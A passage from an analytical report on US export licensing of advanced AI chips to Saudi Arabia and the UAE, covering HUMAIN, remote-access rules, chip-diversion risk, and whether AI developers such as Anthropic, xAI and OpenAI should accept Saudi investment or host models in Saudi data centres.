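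The Trump family's business interests may also explain the rule change. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Her statement points to an obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that the purchase caused the rule change.

The same status would not automatically help HUMAIN. The UAE's approval for government agencies excludes state-owned companies, so the Bureau would have to name HUMAIN separately. G42 and Core42 will stay on the list after 6 April 2027 only if they become American companies by then or win a new approval. Saudi Arabia seems very unlikely to let its national AI company become American.

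### Chinese customers in Saudi data centres

A licence controls where a chip goes, but until recently it was much less clear who could use the chip once it was there. A company in Beijing can rent GPUs in Riyadh over a network and train a model on them without importing anything. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with this kind of remote access.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total. At 60,000 TPP each, that is 200 GB300s, which need about 0.6 MW at the usual 3.1 kW per chip. HUMAIN's cloud probably had around 470 comparable chips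 in August 2026, so Chinese customers could have crossed the threshold by renting less than half of them. Fewer than 100 Vera Rubin chips would be enough.

The threshold covers rentals far smaller than the many thousands of GPUs needed to train a frontier model. A data-centre company can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work among connected sites, because the rule adds linked data centres together. It could in principle keep a small number of chips for Chinese customers at each of several separate sites, but these would be of little use for a large training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly.

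The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social-media users see. This leaves Chinese internet companies some access, though a data centre may struggle to verify that a customer is using GPUs to recommend videos and not to train a language model.

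The Commerce Department says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions or a lower export status. That gives the Saudi government good reason to police HUMAIN's customers if it hopes to follow the UAE into A:5.

The rule extended the ordinary licence requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Bureau considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips pass to buyers or countries not authorised to have them. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in these five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports. The published terms include no such exemption for Saudi Arabia.

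| Destination | Local AI company | American cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | needs a licence | needs a licence |
| UAE | no licence for G42 and Core42 | no licence for the eight listed companies |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | needs a licence | no licence, subject to reporting |

On paper, then, Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than the one it plans with HUMAIN. This puts Saudi Arabia at a disadvantage as it tries to attract American cloud companies.

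### The dispute over selling to the Gulf

Supporters of the sales argue that to stay ahead of China, the United States needs more computing power than it can build at home, and that the Gulf has the money and energy to provide it. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute makes this case and adds that clear American terms would encourage emerging markets to choose US technology over Chinese alternatives. In the Gulf, the Chinese alternative is usually Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips.

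The Saudi record gives this argument only partial support. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in September 2023, before the licence requirement applied to the Gulf, so the availability of American chips had not kept it out. It is also unclear whether Huawei could replace Nvidia at the scale HUMAIN wants. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Its output may have grown since, but HUMAIN's 3 GW would require nearly a million Nvidia chips. Huawei is a more plausible supplier for ordinary cloud services or a small government system than for the whole Saudi programme.

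American pressure seems to have changed what Saudi companies say about China. Amit Midha, then head of PIF's manufacturing company Alat, said in May 2024 that it would divest from China if Washington asked. HUMAIN's Tareq Amin has said that the company will not buy Huawei equipment. Both assurances have limits. Alat later completed its investment in Lenovo, which was consistent with Midha's promise as long as nobody in Washington objected. Amin's assurance covers the equipment HUMAIN buys but not which customers can use its chips remotely.

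Aramco, HUMAIN's minority owner, is a more awkward case because its venture-capital arm, Prosperity7, joined a 2024 funding round for Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025. A small shareholding doesn't give Zhipu any chips, and under the November 2026 rule HUMAIN's suppliers would need a licence if HUMAIN rented Zhipu more than about 200 GB300s. But the investment shows that Saudi state companies were willing to back both American and Chinese AI, at least until the US government made them choose.

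Critics of the sales worry most that the chips will be diverted. The Megaspeed case is now drawing attention in Washington. The company reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If the reports are right, large quantities of chips can be diverted through an apparently legitimate buyer. No comparable public evidence exists against HUMAIN, but it has had few chips to divert so far, so its clean record is still weak evidence that it won't divert them.

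The administration itself allows chip sales to China, which complicates the argument. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on licences for certain chips bound for China. A congressional committee later found that the government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If all of them were H200s, an older Nvidia chip with about a quarter of a GB300's TPP, they would still have nearly seven times the computing power of the chips in HUMAIN's licence. With that much available directly, Chinese companies have less reason to smuggle older chips through Saudi Arabia, so the risk in the Gulf is mainly that they will smuggle the newest ones.

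The licence system protects American leverage better than critics sometimes allow when they warn that it will be lost once the chips are abroad. HUMAIN has permission for a small fraction of the chips it wants, its chips will need replacing within several years, and Washington can refuse each new batch or attach conditions to it. Licence-free access gives up much of this leverage. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that, under the UAE's new terms, officials would no longer have room to argue over licences for companies like G42. If the aim is to preserve leverage over Saudi Arabia, keeping the kingdom in D:4 is a fairly good way to do it, though it means slower construction and some Saudi resentment.

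Congress has so far had little success in taking control of these decisions from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final bill that December did not include it. The Commerce Department moved the UAE into A:5 without a vote in Congress or a public comment period, and it could do the same for Saudi Arabia.

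## Should AI developers take Saudi money and use Saudi data centres?

A small shareholding gives Saudi Arabia part of an AI developer's profits but very little say in what the developer does. A data centre in the kingdom gives the Saudi state physical control of the building, its electricity and its network links, so the case against using one is considerably stronger. Critics of the kingdom's human-rights record object to both, with good reason, but developers' usual replies are much more convincing about shares than about data centres.

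### What each kind of deal gives the kingdom

A passive shareholder's rights depend on the company's charter. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had to publish its voting rules when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company's seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and all the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9%. That vote elects only three of the seven directors. The other four are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees choose their own successors. A fund that bought a tenth of the ordinary shares would therefore have about 5% of the vote for those three directors.

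Shareholders without votes can still have influence, because a company that expects to need more money from an investor has a reason not to annoy it.

An investor gets more from an investment with conditions than from one without. HUMAIN plans a $10 billion venture fund. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the fund could be larger and could launch by the end of 2026. According to Hancock, it will back only companies that commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employing staff in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. A second vehicle, Humain Limitless, will invest in AI companies inside Saudi Arabia.

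HUMAIN's $10 billion fund would help create the customers the company lacks. Together AI's revenue target with HUMAIN works out at $20 million a year per megawatt. At that price, $10 billion would rent 500 MW for a year. The start-ups won't spend all of it on computing, but whatever they spend with HUMAIN will be recorded as revenue from outside customers, even though HUMAIN supplied the money. Prospective shareholders would need to know how much of HUMAIN's revenue comes from companies it has funded.

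HUMAIN has already made one deal of this kind. In November 2025 it led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video-generation models. Luma agreed to become a customer of Project Halo, a planned 2 GW data-centre cluster in Saudi Arabia. In September 2026, HUMAIN's target for all its AI computing in 2030 was 1.9 GW, so Luma is unlikely to get a 2 GW cluster soon.

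Hosting models in Saudi data centres gives the kingdom the most leverage. A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The host government can order the data centre's operator to hand over customers' data, and it can also send people into the building or cut off the power. Encryption makes the weights much harder to steal, and the newest chips can protect them even while the model is running, but neither prevents a shutdown.

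The more of its computing a developer keeps in Saudi Arabia, the more a shutdown would hurt it. HUMAIN has agreed to set aside at least 50 MW for the next models from Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. That is enough power for about 16,000 GPUs. One of the largest American developers could lose that many GPUs and carry on, but a company of Cohere's size might have to delay a model.

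The risk of theft also depends on the model. HUMAIN will host models from the American start-up Reflection AI, and the two companies are exploring a deal for computing capacity, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). Reflection's models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and hosting them gives Saudi Arabia no additional access to the weights.

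### Anthropic's refusal and its change of mind

In early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its 8% stake in Anthropic, the company ruled out Saudi buyers. Its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report summarised by The Block. Anthropic's founders could reject buyers but took no part in the sale talks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. The shares reportedly carried no votes, so the executives were presumably worried about something other than formal control.

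The refusal did not extend to the rest of the Gulf. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought about $500 million of FTX's shares in Anthropic. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, says it bought FTX's whole 8% stake, but other buyers took much of it. The money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

On 20 July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a Slack message obtained by Wired that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. His main reason was the amount of money available in the Middle East, which he put at "easily $100B or more". Without it, he wrote, staying at the frontier would be substantially harder. He accepted that the investment would enrich "dictators" and called this a real downside, but he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle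 to run a business on.

He also argued that Anthropic could not hold back alone. He would have preferred a common limit on AI companies' dealings with the Gulf, but the attempt to get one had failed. According to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025), he described the typical position of Anthropic's rivals as "outsourcing our largest 5GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine". He argued that this put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and that it needed to make up some of that disadvantage in a less objectionable way.

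According to Wired, Amodei still opposed building data centres for large training clusters in the Middle East, because authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. Any Gulf investment in Anthropic would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". But he doubted that this limit would hold completely. The implicit promise of money in later rounds could give investors "some soft power", he wrote, and the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to other things.

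Critics called the memo a reversal, and on the question of funding it was. Nine months earlier, Amodei had written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* cites that passage alongside the memo. The two positions are compatible if investors really get no say in the technology, but the memo is more open than most corporate statements about why they might get some.

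His 5 GW example fits the UAE better than Saudi Arabia for now. HUMAIN's published targets for 2030 are all well below 5 GW, and its goal of over 6 GW is for 2034. Even if it built on schedule and served nobody else, it could not host a training run of that size until the early 2030s.

Anthropic took its first Gulf state money in September 2025, when it named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Zawya reports that the Qatari fund also joined the next two rounds, of $30 billion and $65 billion. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, co-led the $30 billion round and bought more shares in the stock-market listing, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). Anthropic lists MGX but no Saudi fund among the significant investors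 in its $65 billion round.

Amodei thought repeat investment of this kind might create soft power. There is no public evidence that either fund has used such power to change a decision at Anthropic, though outsiders would probably not know if one had.

The argument that Anthropic needs Gulf money is weaker than it was in 2025. According to Zinner, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale alongside it, more than the $100 billion Amodei hoped the Middle East might provide. MGX supplied some of the $117 billion. Anthropic will want more capital because it has about $900 billion of long-term spending commitments, but it can now raise much of that capital from the public.

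The listing also means Anthropic can no longer keep Saudi investors out. PIF can buy ordinary shares on the Nasdaq, although the US government could review a purchase that came with a board seat or access to sensitive technology. Anthropic can still refuse to sign a private deal with special terms or to use a Saudi data centre.

### xAI and OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI accepted Saudi money and a Saudi data-centre project. Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, bought shares in xAI in 2024. PIF owns almost 17% of Kingdom Holding, so PIF had a small indirect stake in xAI from then on.

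HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion funding round in early 2026. In an announcement carried by Zawya, it described itself as a "significant minority shareholder". Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI that February, and HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares. Press reports valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion in the merger. On those figures, HUMAIN's $3 billion was 1.2% of xAI and became about 0.24% of the combined company. SpaceX has since listed on the stock market, so HUMAIN can probably sell its stake, but the stake gives it almost no say over xAI's models.

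The partnership between xAI and HUMAIN matters more than the shares. Besides their planned 500 MW data centre, the two companies intend to deploy Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the kingdom (Bowden, 2026, *xAI Receives $3B Investment From Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN*). If the data centre goes ahead, which is uncertain, it will give Saudi Arabia far more leverage over xAI than the shares ever did.

OpenAI says it wants to spread "democratic AI". In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres with foreign governments, and defined democratic AI to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Its first partner was the UAE, which is not a democracy. OpenAI might answer that American technology under American supervision is better for the Emirates than the alternative, but that argument is about American influence and has little to do with democracy.

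The same definition would fit poorly for a data centre run by HUMAIN, whose chairman is the kingdom's de facto ruler. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on an advisory board for the Saudi project Neom and suspended his role in October 2018, after the journalist Jamal Khashoggi disappeared. Kurko notes that Altman was among the executives who accompanied President Trump to the Gulf in May 2025. The following month, The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed an investment by PIF.

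OpenAI's most recent Gulf agreements are the four it signed with Abu Dhabi at the start of November 2026, which cover uses such as government permits and Mubadala's investment work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds in the region were also discussing a share of a possible $20–30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly and co-led a $122 billion round. Because OpenAI is not publicly listed, it is more exposed than Anthropic to the soft power that Amodei described.

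### The objections

Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi columnist for The Washington Post, in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in October 2018. In an assessment published in 2021, US intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The crown prince denies ordering the killing, and Trump defended him when the prince visited Washington in November 2025. Prince Mohammed chairs both PIF and HUMAIN, so a developer that does business with either is also doing business with him.

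*The Man Who Bought the World* (2024), a Human Rights Watch report, connects the fund itself to Jamal Khashoggi's killing. The killers travelled on jets owned by a charter company that the Saudi authorities had transferred to PIF the year before, following the crown prince's mass detention of businessmen and royals. Owning the planes doesn't show that PIF's managers knew of the plan. Human Rights Watch also found that PIF had benefited from assets seized without due process, and it linked the fund's building projects to forced evictions and the abuse of migrant workers. On this view, PIF is one of the ways the crown prince exercises power, and its returns strengthen him.

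The kingdom also punishes speech severely. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with a tiny online following, to death over his posts and YouTube activity. Another court later replaced the sentence with 30 years in prison. People tell chatbots things they would not post in public, and a company that keeps records of those conversations in Riyadh has to expect the security services to ask for them.

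Saudi Arabia has obtained user data from an American technology company before. US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing on information about the kingdom's critics. A jury convicted one of them in 2022, and the other had fled to Saudi Arabia. Kingdom Holding owned Twitter shares at the time, but the alleged spying relied on recruited employees, so limits on shareholders' rights would not have prevented it. HUMAIN's venture fund may require companies to employ staff in the kingdom, where the state can pressure them and their families.

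The longer-term objection is that if the most capable AI models become a major source of military and economic power, a state that hosts much of a developer's computing capacity could demand early access, weaker restrictions on use or help with surveillance. It would rarely need to make an open threat. Each new data centre would make it harder for the developer to leave, and the developer might begin to lobby Washington on Saudi Arabia's behalf.

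Some critics add that AI deals launder the kingdom's image. In 2017, when Saudi women could not legally drive, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia at the Future Investment Initiative, PIF's annual conference in Riyadh. This suggests that the kingdom will use AI for publicity when it can. Many executives boycotted the conference in 2018 after Khashoggi's death, but it soon recovered, and Amin announced his plan to list HUMAIN there in 2025. That recovery suggests that one company's refusal to make AI deals would do little lasting damage to the kingdom's reputation.

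### How well the replies work

Developers reply, as Amodei did, that their rivals will take the money anyway. This is partly right for shareholdings. If Anthropic had refused MGX, the Emirati fund could have put more into OpenAI or xAI, and Anthropic would have had less to spend. But refusing can still make a difference, because few other investments would have enriched Abu Dhabi as much. MGX's unrealised gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion on 19 November 2026, more than PIF's net profit for 2025. The reply also doesn't answer the moral objection, since a company is still responsible for the partners it chooses.

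The argument is weaker for data centres. If several developers move their training to the kingdom, it gains more leverage over the industry, and a rival's move there doesn't protect the company that follows. The argument better supports a common rule. The US government could write limits on training frontier models into export licences, which would remove the competitive disadvantage that Amodei complained about.

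The best answer to fears about control is that minority shares carry few rights, at least for a company with a charter like Anthropic's. But that answer does not apply to data centres, because HUMAIN could switch off the chips a developer relies on without owning any of its shares.

The argument that excluding Saudi Arabia favours China is mostly about chips. On money, the argument is that Saudi funds would back Chinese developers instead. Aramco's venture-capital arm has already invested in one, but those companies seem to be limited more by access to advanced chips than by money. The argument is stronger for data centres, because without American equipment Saudi Arabia would have reason to buy whatever Huawei could supply. Even so, it supports selling chips to Saudi Arabia and does not require American developers to put their best models there. HUMAIN could use licensed chips for ALLaM,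 open-weight models and government services while frontier developers kept their unreleased weights elsewhere.

A developer might still want to build in the Gulf if it were by far the best place to do so. Alexander (2026) argues in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* that the region remains well placed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that computing equipment makes up most of a data centre's capital cost and is priced similarly worldwide, so cheap land and labour matter little. It proposes that democracies pool their power generation, capital and supply chains. Pooling would take longer to organise than a contract with HUMAIN, and a developer may value speed more than a small saving. Even so, the Gulf is convenient for most developers but not necessary.

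### The safeguards Saudi Arabia offers

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) published non-binding AI ethics principles in 2023, including fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. In 2026 SDAIA and other regulators added a Responsible AI Policy and a national framework for managing AI risks, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026). These documents may well improve how Saudi companies and ministries build ordinary AI systems. But they offer little protection against the state, because Mohammed bin Salman also chairs SDAIA's board and no independent court or regulator can overrule him.

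Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023 and the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, and it has a representative on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report. None of this limits what the government may do with a foreign company's servers.

The draft Global AI Hub Law deals with that question more directly. The Saudi communications regulator opened a consultation on it on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft would create "data embassies", which are data centres in the kingdom where a foreign country's law governs the data and services. It provides for three types:

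- private hubs, which a foreign government runs for itself
- extended hubs, which a company runs under an agreement with a foreign government
- virtual hubs, where a provider hosts customers' data under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved

An AI developer would most likely use an extended or a virtual hub.

The law appeared not to be in force as of June 2026, when the latest available source, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, described it as a draft under review. That source is a blog post and therefore weak. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* had predicted a final text in early 2026. The law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette.

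It seems mistaken, or at least premature, to expect the law to also help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips, as some analysts did according to a May 2025 Computer Weekly report. A chip in a data embassy is still in Saudi Arabia under US export rules, and the US government granted HUMAIN its November 2025 licence while the law was still a draft.

The best-known data embassy opened under a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith. Both countries belong to the European Union and NATO and have independent courts, so Estonia could turn to courts or shared allies if Luxembourg broke the agreement. An American company in Riyadh would depend mainly on pressure from the US government. The law could still help in routine cases by giving an operator legal grounds to refuse a Saudi request for users' data. In a serious dispute, the developer would be safer if it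 held the encryption keys outside the kingdom and had enough computing power elsewhere to operate without the Saudi site.
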